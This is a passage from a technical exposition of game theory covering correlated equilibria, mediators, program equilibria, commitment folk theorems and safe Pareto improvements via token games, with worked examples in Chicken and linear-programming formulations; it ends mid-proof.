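This leaves the condition for Chicken unchanged, because a player who refuses in order to dare every time acts differently only when the recommendation would have been "swerve". The two concepts can differ when players have three actions. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) gives the example of a mediator for Rock-Paper-Scissors who picks one of the three ties at random. Refusing in advance gains nothing, because the opponent still plays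 each action a third of the time. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent has also heard "rock", and so would gain by switching to paper.

In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors the payoffs always add up to zero, so the players have nothing to gain jointly. Suppose instead that a tie is worth 0.6 to each player, while a win is still worth 1 and a loss −1. The mediator who always picks a tie now gives each player 0.6, and a player who refuses expects only (0.6 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.2. In a correlated equilibrium, ties can occur at most a third of the time, which follows from adding up the conditions that no player gains by switching to whatever beats the recommended action. The two players together therefore get at most 0.4, compared with 1.2 in the coarse correlated equilibrium.

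The third level is commitment, where the players bind themselves to a correlated strategy. The incentive conditions then no longer apply, so every vector in C is available. In Chicken, for example, both players can agree to swerve and get 6 each. Neither kind of correlated equilibrium permits this, because each player would rather dare and get 7 if the other swerves.

In some games, only commitment helps. Seven (2026), in *Correlated optimin*, gives this one:

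| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |

The game has a single Nash equilibrium, with payoffs (1/2, 2/3), and no other correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet Seven finds a correlated strategy with payoffs (8/15, 7/10), which is better for both players, although the column player would gain by disobeying the recommendation to play L. Players who can commit could do even better by playing (D, L) with probability 0.6 and (D, R) with probability 0.4, which gives them (0.6, 0.8).

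### How often recommendations are enough

In *Extreme Equilibria*, Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) study which Nash equilibria a mediator can improve on by recommendations alone. Their results hold for generic games, meaning that a small random change in the payoffs would almost certainly remove any exception. If three or more players randomise in a Nash equilibrium of a generic game, some correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff.

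The reason is easiest to see when each of n players has two actions. The correlated equilibria form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and the total payoff is highest at one of its corners. There are at most 2n incentive conditions, so a corner assigns positive probability to at most 2n + 1 outcomes. But if all n players randomise independently in a Nash equilibrium, all 2ⁿ outcomes can occur. With three players, that is 8 outcomes, more than the 7 a corner allows, so the Nash equilibrium is not a corner. The mediator can therefore shift probability between outcomes without giving anyone a reason to disobey. Rudov and colleagues show that, in generic games, some of these shifts change the total payoff.

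Making every player better off takes more randomisation. In a generic game with n players, if at least 8 + log₂ n of them randomise in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium gives every player a strictly higher payoff. In a game with 1,024 players, 18 are enough. This threshold grows slowly because raising n payoffs at once takes about n independent directions in which the mediator can shift the equilibrium, and each additional randomising player doubles a lower bound on the number of such directions.

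No game with fewer than twelve players can meet this condition, so it does not cover disputes between two countries. The condition is not necessary, since a mediator can raise both players' payoffs in Chicken, a two-player game, from 4.67 to 5.25. The larger limitation for players who delegate is that these are improvements in expected payoffs over an equilibrium the players already know. They are unsafe in the sense used for the Demand Game, because a driver who would have dared unopposed and got 7 might swerve under the mediator's plan and get 2.

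Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg look for games where correlation adds nothing. They describe delegation to a shared intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel, which chooses a joint distribution for everyone who delegates. What it can sustain depends on how it can respond to a player who opts out. If it cannot respond, it can sustain exactly the coarse correlated equilibria. If it can have all the remaining players punish the one who opted out, it can sustain any correlated strategy that gives each player at least what that player can guarantee against hostile opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first kind of intermediary can sustain only mutual defection, while the second can also sustain cooperation.

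In some games, even the strong intermediary can sustain only one outcome. In one of their examples, two drivers can each pay c for parking or park illegally at one of m spots. An inspector fines only the first offender found, who pays t. If t is more than 2c, every outcome in which somebody doesn't pay for parking costs the two drivers more than 2c in total. At least one of them then expects to lose more than c, and would do better to opt out and pay for parking. So the intermediary can sustain only the outcome in which both pay for parking. With ten spots, a fine slightly above 2c is enough to rule out every other outcome, although paying for parking strictly dominates parking illegally only if the fine is above 10c.

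### Mediators, punishment and the minimax condition

The strong intermediary resembles what Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz call a mediator, a reliable party that announces beforehand how it will play for anyone who signs up. Players can decline and play the game directly.

In Chicken, the mediator could announce that it will swerve for both players if both sign up, and dare for a player who signs up alone. If one player signs up, the other gets 6 by signing up too. A player who stays out faces an opponent who dares, and can get at most 2, by swerving. Both players signing up is therefore an equilibrium. A mediator can also choose between outcomes at random, which lets it carry out correlated strategies.

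The threat is risky for the player it is meant to protect, because a lone signatory crashes if the other player stays out and dares. This problem does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the mediator cooperates if both players sign up and defects on behalf of a lone signatory, who would have wanted to defect anyway, so signing up is never worse than playing directly. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in a stronger kind of stability, in which no group of players can gain by leaving together.

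The payoff of 2 that the deviator gets in Chicken is that player's minimax payoff, also called the threat point. For player i, it is

vᵢ = min over σ₋ᵢ of max over σᵢ of uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ),

where σᵢ is a mixed strategy of player i, a probability distribution over that player's actions, and σ₋ᵢ contains the mixed strategies of the others. The others try to hold player i down, and player i replies as well as possible. An agreement that gives player i less than vᵢ cannot last, because player i can do better by leaving, however harshly the others respond. An agreement that gives every player at least vᵢ can last, provided that the others can credibly threaten to punish whoever leaves. This is the minimax condition. In the Demand Game, each country's minimax payoff is 0, since the best reply to an invading army is to arm and refrain.

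With three or more players, punishers can sometimes hold a player to a lower payoff if they correlate their actions. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and a third bets either that they will not both show heads or that they will not both show tails. The third player gets 1 for a correct bet and 0 otherwise. If the first two secretly toss one coin and both show its result, either bet wins half the time. If they must randomise independently, they can do no better than each toss a fair coin, and the third player wins three times out of four. The third player's minimax payoff is thus 0.5 against coordinated opponents and 0.75 against independent ones, so coordinated punishers can enforce more agreements.

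### Contracts that read each other

Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004) needs no mediator. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical. Tennenholtz proved that some program equilibrium produces any payoff vector that satisfies the minimax condition and that the players can reach by mixing independently.

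Requiring players to mix independently can rule out higher payoffs. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a game in which two players either fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 0. Under independent mixing, the players' expected payoffs are equal only if both fight with the same probability f. Each then expects 2f² + 10f(1 − f), which is at most 3.125, at f = 5/8. If they instead let a shared coin flip decide which of them fights, each expects 5.

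The commitment folk theorem closes this gap. For any finite game between two players, Kalai and colleagues construct a set of commitments such that every point of C that satisfies the minimax condition is the payoff of some Nash equilibrium in the choice of commitments. Taking part is voluntary, as each player may also simply choose an action. The construction works as follows:

1. Each player submits a correlated strategy, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action.
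2. If both have submitted the same correlated strategy, a fixed rule adds the two numbers, drops the whole part and uses the remainder to draw the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If the strategies differ, or if a player has declined to commit, both players take their fallback actions.

In equilibrium, each player picks the number uniformly at random. This makes the remainder uniform whatever the other player submits, so neither player can bias the lottery and they don't need an outsider to run it. Each player draws the fallback action from the mixed strategy that limits the other player to the minimax payoff. A player who submits a different correlated strategy therefore gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no more than the agreement gives them.

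In a low-tech version, each player seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope, under a contract that gives one player their preferred outcome if the numbers match and the other player theirs if the numbers differ. In a Battle of the Sexes with payoffs (3, 2) and (2, 3), a player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability has an expected payoff of 2.5, whichever number the other player seals.

Conditional commitments can easily become circular. If two shops both promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each commitment depend on the other player's commitment, not on the action that results from it. In their example, each spouse in a divorce hires either a flexible or a tough lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and fight tough ones. Both spouses can then safely hire a flexible lawyer, even though the settlement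 itself is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the folk theorem to players with private information. Players can condition both their actions and the disclosure of their information on the others' commitments. If someone deviates, the rest punish the deviator without revealing their information to them.

### Safe plans as program equilibria

Program games usually require players to specify how their programs will choose, which players who delegate cannot do because they do not know how their representatives will decide. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a command that tells the representative to play a given game as well as possible. With this command, the players can turn any SPI Γˢ into a program that they all submit. The program has the representative play Γˢ if all the other players have submitted the same program, and plays the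 minimax strategy against player j if j has submitted something else.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this is a program equilibrium if the default gives each player at least the minimax payoff in expectation. A player who deviates gets at most vᵢ, and

vᵢ ≤ E[uᵢ(Π(Γ))] ≤ E[uᵢ(Π(Γˢ))].

The first inequality is the assumption about the default, and the second holds because Γˢ is an SPI. The players only need to trust their representatives to do no worse than the minimax payoff, without knowing any of these expected values.

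In two-player games, this trust is a modest assumption. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a mixed strategy that secures vᵢ whatever the opponent does, so a representative who expected less could switch to it. However, the elimination and isomorphism assumptions do not guarantee that representatives would switch, since they allow representatives who always go to war and so get less than the minimax payoff. The leaders' plan is stable even then, because each of its outcomes gives both countries at least 0. The argument only requires that the SPI itself provides the minimax payoff, and the condition on the default is a convenient way to ensure this.

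The programs compare their texts because the more natural approach, in which each program runs the other to predict what it will do, would create an endless loop. Comparing texts avoids the loop but is brittle, since two programs that behave identically will punish each other if their texts differ by one character. Researchers have devised more tolerant programs, some that prove theorems about each other and others that simulate each other, and DiGiovanni and colleagues use programs that can renegotiate a poor result.

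### Stable agreements and unknown defaults

The folk theorems describe a large set of stable agreements that does not depend on the default. In Chicken, every point of C that gives each player at least 2 is stable, including mutual swerving, the coin toss, and an agreement under which the same player always dares. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the players need considerable coordination to settle on one of so many equilibria. They compare the problem to an estate agent's office with an unlimited supply of contracts, where nothing happens unless the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They expect that the two would usually agree on a contract by talking beforehand.

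Talking is less likely to help if the parties cannot tell whether signing an agreement would leave them better off. Suppose the drivers in Chicken delegate and know only that the default might be (7, 2) or (2, 7). A fixed payoff vector would have to give each driver at least 7, or 14 in total, to be certain to leave both at least as well off as the default, but no point of C gives more than 12 in total. So although many agreements are stable, no agreement on a single point of C is sure to be at least as good as the default for both drivers.

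The players can get round this by making the correlated strategy depend on what the representatives would have done. They could replace only the crash with mutual swerving and leave the other three outcomes unchanged. If the default is the equilibrium in which both sides randomise, this adds 6 × 1/9 to each player's expected payoff, raising it from 4.67 to 5.33. That is more than the best symmetric correlated equilibrium provides, and neither player is worse off in any outcome. The plan requires changing one outcome without changing how the representatives choose. A token game makes this possible by having the representatives pick meaningless labels, with each combination of labels triggering a correlated strategy.

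## The exact set of payoffs that safe plans can reach

In a token game with assigned utilities, the original players invent tokens for their representatives to choose from, tell the representatives how to value each combination of tokens, and decide in advance which correlated strategy of the real game each combination will trigger. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a perfect-coordination token game and write it as (Aˢ, **u**ˢ, **u**ᵉ), where Aˢ is the set of token combinations, **u**ˢ contains the assigned utilities, and **u**ᵉ contains the payoff vectors that the original players expect from the correlated strategies. The assigned utilities can be any numbers, but every value of **u**ᵉ must lie in the feasible set C.

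### Choosing tokens instead of actions

Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia have only their military actions, DM and RM. They are then playing plain Chicken, and the leaders' plan is not available. With tokens, they can proceed as follows:

1. Each parliament gives its commission two tokens, D̂ and R̂, which have no meaning of their own.
2. The parliaments tell Alice and Bob to value each pair of tokens as they would have valued the matching military outcome.
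3. Alice and Bob each choose a token without seeing the other's choice, and then reveal them.
4. The two countries carry out whatever the parliaments have attached to that pair of tokens.

| Tokens | Assigned utilities | What the countries do | Real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| D̂, D̂ | −3, −3 | both play RM | 1, 1 |
| D̂, R̂ | 2, 0 | Aliceland plays DM, Bobbesia plays RM | 2, 0 |
| R̂, D̂ | 0, 2 | Aliceland plays RM, Bobbesia plays DM | 0, 2 |
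| R̂, R̂ | 1, 1 | both play RM | 1, 1 |

Alice and Bob face an exact copy of Chicken. If representatives play isomorphic games the same way, they choose D̂ whenever they would have chosen DM. The countries therefore do what they would have done anyway, except that mutual restraint replaces war. The parliaments could also replace war with a coin toss between the two annexations, which is again worth 1 to each country on average.

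### Replacing each outcome separately

A plan that uses the game's own actions has to move whole rows and columns. Tokens remove this restriction because they have no consequences until the players assign some, so the players can choose the real payoffs for each cell without limiting their choice for any other. In the table above, for example, (D̂, D̂) and (R̂, R̂) both lead to mutual restraint.

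As with the leaders' plan, Alice and Bob must care only about the assigned utilities, and each country must be able to verify this about the other's representative.

For a default outcome a, let â be the matching token outcome. The plan is safe if **u**ᵉ(â) ≥ **u**(a) for every a that the default may produce. The payoff vectors that the players may attach to â thus form the set

K(a) = { **y** in C : yᵢ ≥ uᵢ(a) for every player i }.

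With two players, K(a) is the part of C that lies above and to the right of **u**(a), including the edges. If a is on the Pareto frontier, K(a) contains only **u**(a) itself, so the plan has to leave that outcome's payoffs unchanged. Otherwise, K(a) also contains payoffs that are better for at least one player and worse for neither.

If a game has symmetric actions, more than one isomorphism links it to its token copy. This causes no problem, because all isomorphisms between two given games change a player's utilities in the same way, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld show. Each isomorphism must match the player's best outcome in one game with the best in the other, and the worst with the worst, and these two points determine the straight line that maps one game's utilities to the other's. The representatives in a copy therefore always reach a token outcome whose assigned utilities equal the payoffs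 of the default outcome, and the real payoffs are at least as high as those.

### Why copies of the original game are enough

Using tokens in more elaborate ways doesn't make any further expected payoffs reachable. Players could invent more tokens than there are actions, assign utilities unlike the original ones, or rely on other beliefs about how the representatives play. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that for every safe token plan Γ′, there is a copy of the original game, with only the real payoffs changed, that is also safe and gives the same expected payoffs.

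To construct the copy, let **u**′ stand for the original players' payoffs in Γ′, and set

**u**ᵉ(â) = E[ **u**′(Π(Γ′)) | Π(Γ) = a ].

The payoff vector attached to â is the average of what Γ′ yields in the cases where the default would have been a. This average lies in C, because every payoff vector that Γ′ can produce lies in C and C is convex. It is at least as good as a for everyone, because Γ′ is safe and so never yields anything worse than a in those cases. Because the copy uses these averages, its expected payoffs match those of Γ′ for each default outcome, and therefore overall.

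For example, suppose that when the default would have paid (1, 1), Γ′ pays (3, 3) half the time and (1, 2) the other half. The copy then attaches their average, (2, 2.5), to the matching token outcome.

If some actions are strictly dominated, the players delete them first and copy only the remaining actions. C still includes the payoffs of the deleted actions, since a correlated strategy may use outcomes that competent representatives would never reach by themselves.

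Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the players must know the expected payoffs to construct the copy, and they may be unable to assign the probabilities needed to calculate them. In the example, the players might know that Γ′ gives payoffs of either (3, 3) or (1, 2) but not how likely each is. A copy with the same expected payoffs exists, but the players can't identify it, so they might reasonably choose Γ′ itself.

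### The formula

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention that their lemma leads directly to a description of all the expected payoffs that safe token plans can reach, but they leave the statement out. It can be derived here in a few lines. Let P(a) be the probability that the default produces a. The reachable set is

R = Σ P(a) · K(a), summed over all default outcomes a.

Adding sets in this way means picking one point from each K(a), multiplying it by P(a), and adding up the results. R is the set of all totals that can result.

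First, every safe plan leads to a point in R. By the lemma, we can replace the plan with a copy that has the same expected payoffs. The copy is safe, so it attaches a point of K(a) to each â, and its expected payoff vector is the sum of these points weighted by P(a). Second, each point in R can be reached by some safe plan. The players can take one point from each K(a) and attach it to the matching token outcome, and the isomorphism assumption makes the resulting plan safe.

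A game of Chicken illustrates the formula. The payoffs are (6, 6) if both players swerve, (7, 2) or (2, 7) if only one dares, and (0, 0) if they crash. Suppose each representative independently swerves with probability 2/3, so that each player gets about 4.67 on average by default. All the outcomes other than the crash are on the Pareto frontier, so their payoffs can't change. For the crash, K(a) is all of C, because every point of C gives both players at least 0. R is therefore a copy of C, shrunk to a ninth of its width and height and moved so that its lowest corner is at the default mean. Its other corners are approximately (4.89, 5.44), (5.33, 5.33) and (5.44, 4.89). A plan reaches the middle one by replacing the crash with mutual swerving, and either of the other two by replacing it with an outcome where the same player always dares and the other swerves.

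Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude from their lemma that the reachable set is a convex polygon in two-player games. This follows from the formula because each K(a) is a convex polygon, cut out of C by a vertical and a horizontal line, and a weighted sum of convex polygons is a convex polygon. Convexity also has a more direct explanation. If two plans are safe, the players can attach to each token outcome a coin toss between what the two plans attach to it, which gives another safe plan whose expected payoffs are halfway between theirs.

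### A game with a better outcome that nobody would choose

Oesterheld and Conitzer use a game in which C has more of a bulge than in plain Chicken. Each player has three actions, and the table shows the payoffs for the first two:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | −5, −5 | 4, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

If only one player chooses the third action, c, that player gets −100 and the other gets 10. Action c is strictly dominated for both players, so the representatives play a version of Chicken with the actions a and b. But if both choose c, they get (3, 3), the highest total of any outcome. Where both players get at least 0, the Pareto frontier has two straight edges, one from (0, 4) to (3, 3) and one from (3, 3) to (4, 0).

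Suppose the original players think that the default will pay (4, 0) or (0, 4) with probability 1/4 each, and (1, 1) with probability 1/2. Two representatives who randomised independently could not produce these probabilities, because if each sometimes chose a, they would sometimes both choose it. The numbers describe what the original players are unsure about, such as which conventions their representatives follow. The default mean is

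1/4 · (4, 0) + 1/4 · (0, 4) + 1/2 · (1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5).

The vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) are on the frontier, so each is the only member of its own K(a). For the outcome that pays (1, 1), K(a) is the part of C in which both players get at least 1. This is a quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (1, 11/3), (3, 3) and (11/3, 1). The second corner is on the edge from (0, 4) to (3, 3), where the second player's payoff is 4 − y₁/3, which equals 11/3 at y₁ = 1. The last corner follows by symmetry.

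According to the formula, R consists of all the points 1/4 · (4, 0) + 1/4 · (0, 4) + 1/2 · **y** = (1, 1) + **y**/2, where **y** is in this quadrilateral. The corners of R follow from its corners:

| Payoffs that replace (1, 1) | Expected payoffs of the whole plan |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 (no change) | 1.5, 1.5 |
| 1, 11/3 | 1.5, 17/6 |
| 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 11/3, 1 | 17/6, 1.5 |

Each player can therefore gain up to 4/3 on average if the other gains nothing, or both can gain 1. If the players gave up safety and acted on their forecast, they could choose any point of C that gives each at least 1.5. These points cover an area of 3, while R covers 4/3, so a little under half of the Pareto improvements on the default mean are safe. The safe improvements do not include (3, 3), because a safe plan must give the players (4, 0) or (0, 4) half the time.

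### Finding safe plans by linear programming

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables under constraints that are also linear, and computers can solve such problems in polynomial time. The following one tests whether a payoff vector **y** in C can be improved. Its variables are the probabilities p(b) that a correlated strategy assigns to the outcomes b of the original game:

- Maximise Σᵢ [ Σ p(b) · uᵢ(b) − yᵢ ], where the inner sum runs over all outcomes b.
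- The probabilities p(b) are at least 0 and add up to 1.
- For every player i, Σ p(b) · uᵢ(b) ≥ yᵢ.

The program finds a correlated strategy with the largest total gain among those that make nobody worse off than **y**. If the maximum is 0, **y** is on the Pareto frontier. In the game above, the maximum for (1, 1) is 4, which the players reach at (3, 3), and the maximum for (4, 0) is 0.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this test into an algorithm that decides whether a game has a strict SPI of this kind. The algorithm tests each default outcome in turn and returns yes as soon as it finds one that can be improved, because the players can replace that outcome and leave the others unchanged. It returns no if every default outcome is on the frontier.

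This takes polynomial time, whereas the same question is NP-complete if the players can use only the game's own actions. The difficulty in that case comes from matching actions, which tokens make unnecessary. In a two-player game where each player has 20 actions and 10 of them survive elimination, the bound on the search through assignments of actions is about 10³². With tokens, there are only 100 surviving outcomes to test, and each test is a linear program with 400 variables.

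To find the best safe plan and not just any safe plan, one can put all the default outcomes into a single program. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give such a program. Let q(a, b) be the probability with which the plan carries out b when the default would have been a:

- Maximise Σ wᵢ(a) · q(a, b) · uᵢ(b), summed over all players i, default outcomes a and outcomes b.
- For every a, the probabilities q(a, b) are at least 0 and add up to 1.
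- For every a and every player i, Σ q(a, b) · uᵢ(b) ≥ uᵢ(a), summed over all outcomes b.

The weights wᵢ(a) set the program's objective. If wᵢ(a) = P(a) for every player, the program maximises the players' expected total payoff. If the weights are 0 for everyone but one player, it finds the safe plan that is best for that player. If the players disagree about the default, each player's weights can come from their own forecast.

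No constraint links one default outcome to another, so the program splits into a separate problem for each. In the game above, only the replacement for (1, 1) remains to be chosen. The best replacement is (3, 3) if the larger of the weights on the two players' payoffs is less than three times the smaller. If it is more than three times the smaller, the best replacement is the corner that favours the player with the larger weight.

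Some objectives have no optimal strict SPI, because a strict SPI must have a positive total gain. For example, no strict SPI has the smallest total gain, since there is always another with a gain closer to 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld handle such cases by solving the program twice. They first find the objective's best value, then hold the objective there and maximise the players' total gain. If the gain is positive, the solution is an optimal strict SPI. If it is 0, they mix the solution with a small share of any strict SPI, which gives a strict SPI whose objective is as close to the best value as one likes.

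Some useful objectives need no probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention one, which is to maximise the smallest improvement over all players and all outcomes. If a default outcome is on the Pareto frontier, some player gains nothing there under any safe plan, so the smallest improvement is always 0 and the objective can't distinguish between safe plans.

### Plans that respond to a revealed default

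Sauerberg and Oesterheld wrote their program for players who have no tokens but can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. Their examples include a player who planned to copy a public figure's strategy and one who planned to follow the recommendation of a paper not yet published. If all the players can reveal their defaults, they can agree on a response to each default outcome. They need neither assigned utilities nor the isomorphism assumption, because the default itself determines what happens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that such agreements allow the same class of SPIs as token games with assigned utilities.

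The revelation has to be credible because the agreement gives the players a reason to lie. In Chicken, once the players have agreed to replace a crash with mutual swerving, each does better by reporting "dare" whatever the other reports. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the ability to reveal one's default a strong assumption. In a token game, the assigned utilities serve the same purpose as credible revelation by giving the representatives a reason to avoid an outcome that no longer does any harm.

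### What the device demands

A token game adds a second round. The representatives first choose their tokens and see each other's choices, and then somebody has to carry out the correlated strategy. Both steps can be simple. In a related kind of token game, Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players write their tokens on paper, turn them over together, and draw the outcome with coin flips that everyone can observe, so anyone can check whether the players did what the draw prescribed.

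But the players also need a reason to obey the draw. In the game above, a player who breaks an agreement to play (c, c) gets 10 instead of 3 and leaves the other with −100. The second round therefore requires binding commitments, even though the representatives choose their tokens without any.

When a token outcome triggers a lottery, the plan is safe only in terms of expected payoffs. For example, to replace (1, 1) with (1, 11/3), the lottery must give (0, 4) with probability 2/3 and (3, 3) with probability 1/3. The first player still expects 1, but gets 0 two times out of three. If the players also want to be safe after the draw, they may use only outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the default outcome. In this game, that leaves only (1, 1) and (3, 3) as replacements for (1, 1), and R shrinks to the line segment from (1.5, 1.5) to (2.5, 2.5).

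The coordination must also not change the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer's doubt about Chicken, where drivers earn admiration by taking a real risk, applies especially to token plans. Once the drivers have replaced the crash with mutual swerving, daring is no longer dangerous, and their friends may stop admiring it. The payoff of 7 for daring unopposed would then fall, although the plan was supposed to leave that outcome unchanged. A driver who would have dared unopposed by default would be worse off, so the plan would not be safe.

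The existence algorithm also requires the players to know the support of the default. They do not need to know it to make a plan safe, because a plan that attaches a point of K(a) to every outcome that survives elimination is safe whatever the support is. But without knowing the support, they cannot be sure that the plan will ever improve their payoffs. In the game above, (a, a) never happens under the example's forecast, so a plan that replaced only this outcome would gain nothing, even though (a, a) survives elimination and its payoffs of (−5, −5) leave much room for improvement.

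The set R depends on the probabilities P(a) but the sets K(a) do not, so players with conflicting forecasts still agree on which plans are safe. Suppose each player in the game above is 80 per cent sure that the default will give them 4, and otherwise expects it to give (1, 1). Each then values the default at 0.8 · 4 + 0.2 · 1 = 3.4. No single point of C can satisfy both, since they would need a total of at least 6.8 and the highest total in C is 6. But if they replace (1, 1) with (3, 3) and leave the other outcomes alone, each expects 0.8 · 4 + 0.2 · 3 = 3.8, so both have a reason to sign.

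## Two-player bounds that need no probabilities

The formula for the reachable set R weights each default outcome by its probability, and players who delegate often cannot supply these probabilities. For two-player games, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a result (Theorem 15) that uses only the default mean and each player's lowest and highest possible default payoffs. Since many defaults share the same mean and range, the theorem guarantees only what safe plans can reach under all of them.

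### Chords under the frontier

With the first player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the second player's on the vertical axis, the Pareto frontier is the upper right edge of C, and it falls from left to right. Let mᵢ and Mᵢ be the lowest and highest payoffs that player i may get by default, and let **d** = (d₁, d₂) be the default mean.

The projection π₁(x) is the frontier point at which the first player gets x. One finds it by going straight up from x on the horizontal axis. Similarly, π₂(x) is the frontier point at which the second player gets x, and one finds it by going straight to the right from x on the vertical axis. The theorem uses three lines:

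- L₁ is the straight segment from π₁(m₁) to π₁(M₁).
- L₂ is the part of the frontier between π₁(M₁) and π₂(M₂).
- L₃ is the straight segment from π₂(M₂) to π₂(m₂).

L₁ and L₃ are chords, line segments joining two points of the frontier. Because C is convex, each chord lies inside C. Between its endpoints, a chord follows the frontier if the frontier is straight there and runs below it if the frontier bends.

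The projections exist only if each player's worst default payoff is at least as high as that player's lowest payoff on the frontier. The best default payoffs add no further condition, because the frontier includes each player's highest payoff in C. Oesterheld and Conitzer's remark that a projection exists for every payoff a player can feasibly get is true of projections onto the edge of C, but not always of projections onto the frontier, which L₁ and L₃ require.

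The difference matters in plain Chicken, where each country gets between 0 and 2 on the frontier and −3 in war. If war is a possible default, L₁ and L₃ do not exist and the theorem does not apply as stated, although Oesterheld and Conitzer draw a corollary about this game. Using the upper edge of C instead doesn't help, because the highest point of C at −3 is war. L₁ would then run from (−3, −3) to (2, 0), well below the randomising equilibrium's mean payoffs of (0.75, 0.75).

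### Case A: one feasible vector beats every default outcome

In Case A, C contains a vector that is at least as good for both players as every default outcome. With two players, this is true exactly when (M₁, M₂) is in C. By the theorem, a safe plan can then reach any Pareto improvement on **d** that lies on or below at least one of the three lines, meaning that some point on that line is at least as good for both players.

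Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with a diagram that is easy to redraw:

1. Draw the frontier as a solid line, mark the default outcomes with crosses and mark the default mean with a filled circle.
2. Draw vertical dashed lines from the leftmost and rightmost crosses up to the frontier, and join the two points they reach with a dotted line. This is L₁.
3. Draw horizontal dashed lines from the highest and lowest crosses to the right until they reach the frontier, and join those two points. This is L₃, which happens to lie on the frontier in their diagram.
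4. Mark the part of the frontier between L₁ and L₃ as L₂.
5. Shade everything above and to the right of the circle that lies below these lines.

For example, let C have the corners (0, 0), (0, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 0), and let the default give payoffs (1, 3) or (3, 1) with equal probability. The default mean is (2, 2), and (M₁, M₂) = (3, 3) is in C. L₁, L₂ and L₃ all lie on the frontier. L₁ runs from (1, 4.75) to (3, 4.25), L₂ continues through the corner (4, 4) to (4.25, 3), and L₃ continues to (4.75, 1).

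The players reach (2, 4.5) by moving each default outcome straight up to L₁, and (4.5, 2) by moving each one straight right to L₃.

| Default outcome | Moved up to L₁ | Moved right to L₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 1, 4.75 | 4.25, 3 |
| 3, 1 | 3, 4.25 | 4.75, 1 |
| **Mean:** 2, 2 | 2, 4.5 | 4.5, 2 |

Every point of L₂ gives both players at least 3, so the players can reach it by replacing both default outcomes with that point. Mixing these plans with the ones in the table gives the rest of the frontier between (2, 4.5) and (4.5, 2). This part of the frontier contains every frontier point that improves on (2, 2), and the players can also reach every improvement below it, so requiring safety rules out no improvements in this game.

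The points of L₂ don't require tokens, because the players can order their representatives to carry out one fixed correlated strategy. This is a simple SPI, meaning that every outcome of the new game is at least as good for everyone as every possible default outcome. According to Sauerberg and Oesterheld, correlated strategies allow a simple SPI exactly when one of them is at least as good for everyone as every outcome that survives elimination, and better for someone than at least one of these outcomes. The condition for Case A is nearly the same, but it concerns only the outcomes in the support, so it can hold in more games if the players know that some surviving outcomes never occur.

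### Case B: no feasible vector beats them all

If (M₁, M₂) lies outside C, the theorem guarantees only those improvements on **d** that lie on or below both L₁ and L₃. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's diagram for this case, the two chords cross, and the shaded area lies above and to the right of the default mean and below both chords.

The same C produces such a picture if the default yields (0, 4.5) or (4.5, 0) with equal probability. The mean is (2.25, 2.25), and (4.5, 4.5) is not feasible. L₁ runs from (0, 5) to (4.5, 2), and L₃ runs from (2, 4.5) to (5, 0). They cross at (3, 3). The guaranteed area has corners (2.25, 2.25), (2.25, 3.5), (3, 3) and (3.5, 2.25).

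Lying on or below only one chord is not enough here. The point (3.45, 2.7) is on L₁ but above L₃, and no safe plan reaches it. When the default would have paid (0, 4.5), a safe plan must still give the second player at least 4.5, so the first player can get at most 2. To average 3.45, the first player then needs at least 4.9 in the other outcome, which leaves the second player at most 0.4. The second player's average is then at most (4.5 + 0.4)/2 = 2.45, less than the 2.7 required.

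The guarantee is even weaker in the earlier game whose frontier has corners (0, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 0). The default payoffs in that game are (4, 0) or (0, 4) with probability 1/4 each and (1, 1) with probability 1/2. Each player's default payoffs range from 0 to 4, so L₁ and L₃ are the same segment, from (0, 4) to (4, 0), on which y₁ + y₂ = 4. The guaranteed area is the triangle with corners (1.5, 1.5), (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5).

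If both players gain equally, the triangle extends only to (2, 2), although replacing (1, 1) with (3, 3) is safe and yields (2.5, 2.5). The triangle's area is 1/2, while the whole of R has area 4/3. The theorem's condition is thus sufficient but not necessary. The theorem establishes only that safe plans can reach the payoffs inside the shaded area of Oesterheld and Conitzer's diagrams, although they write that an improvement "must be" there.

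### How the proof works

The proof needs only the isomorphism assumption. The conference version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper uses a narrower form of it, which covers only games that differ in their labels, with no rescaling of utilities. This narrower form is enough here because the token copy of a game assigns the same utilities as the original.

The reachable set is convex, and it contains **d** because the players may leave everything unchanged. It is therefore enough to find a few reachable points that surround the promised area.

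In Case A, the first such point comes from moving every default outcome straight up to L₁. This leaves the first player's payoffs as they were. Because L₁ is straight, the average of the new outcomes also lies on L₁, directly above **d**:

E[π₁(**u**(Π(Γ)), L₁)] = π₁(**d**, L₁),

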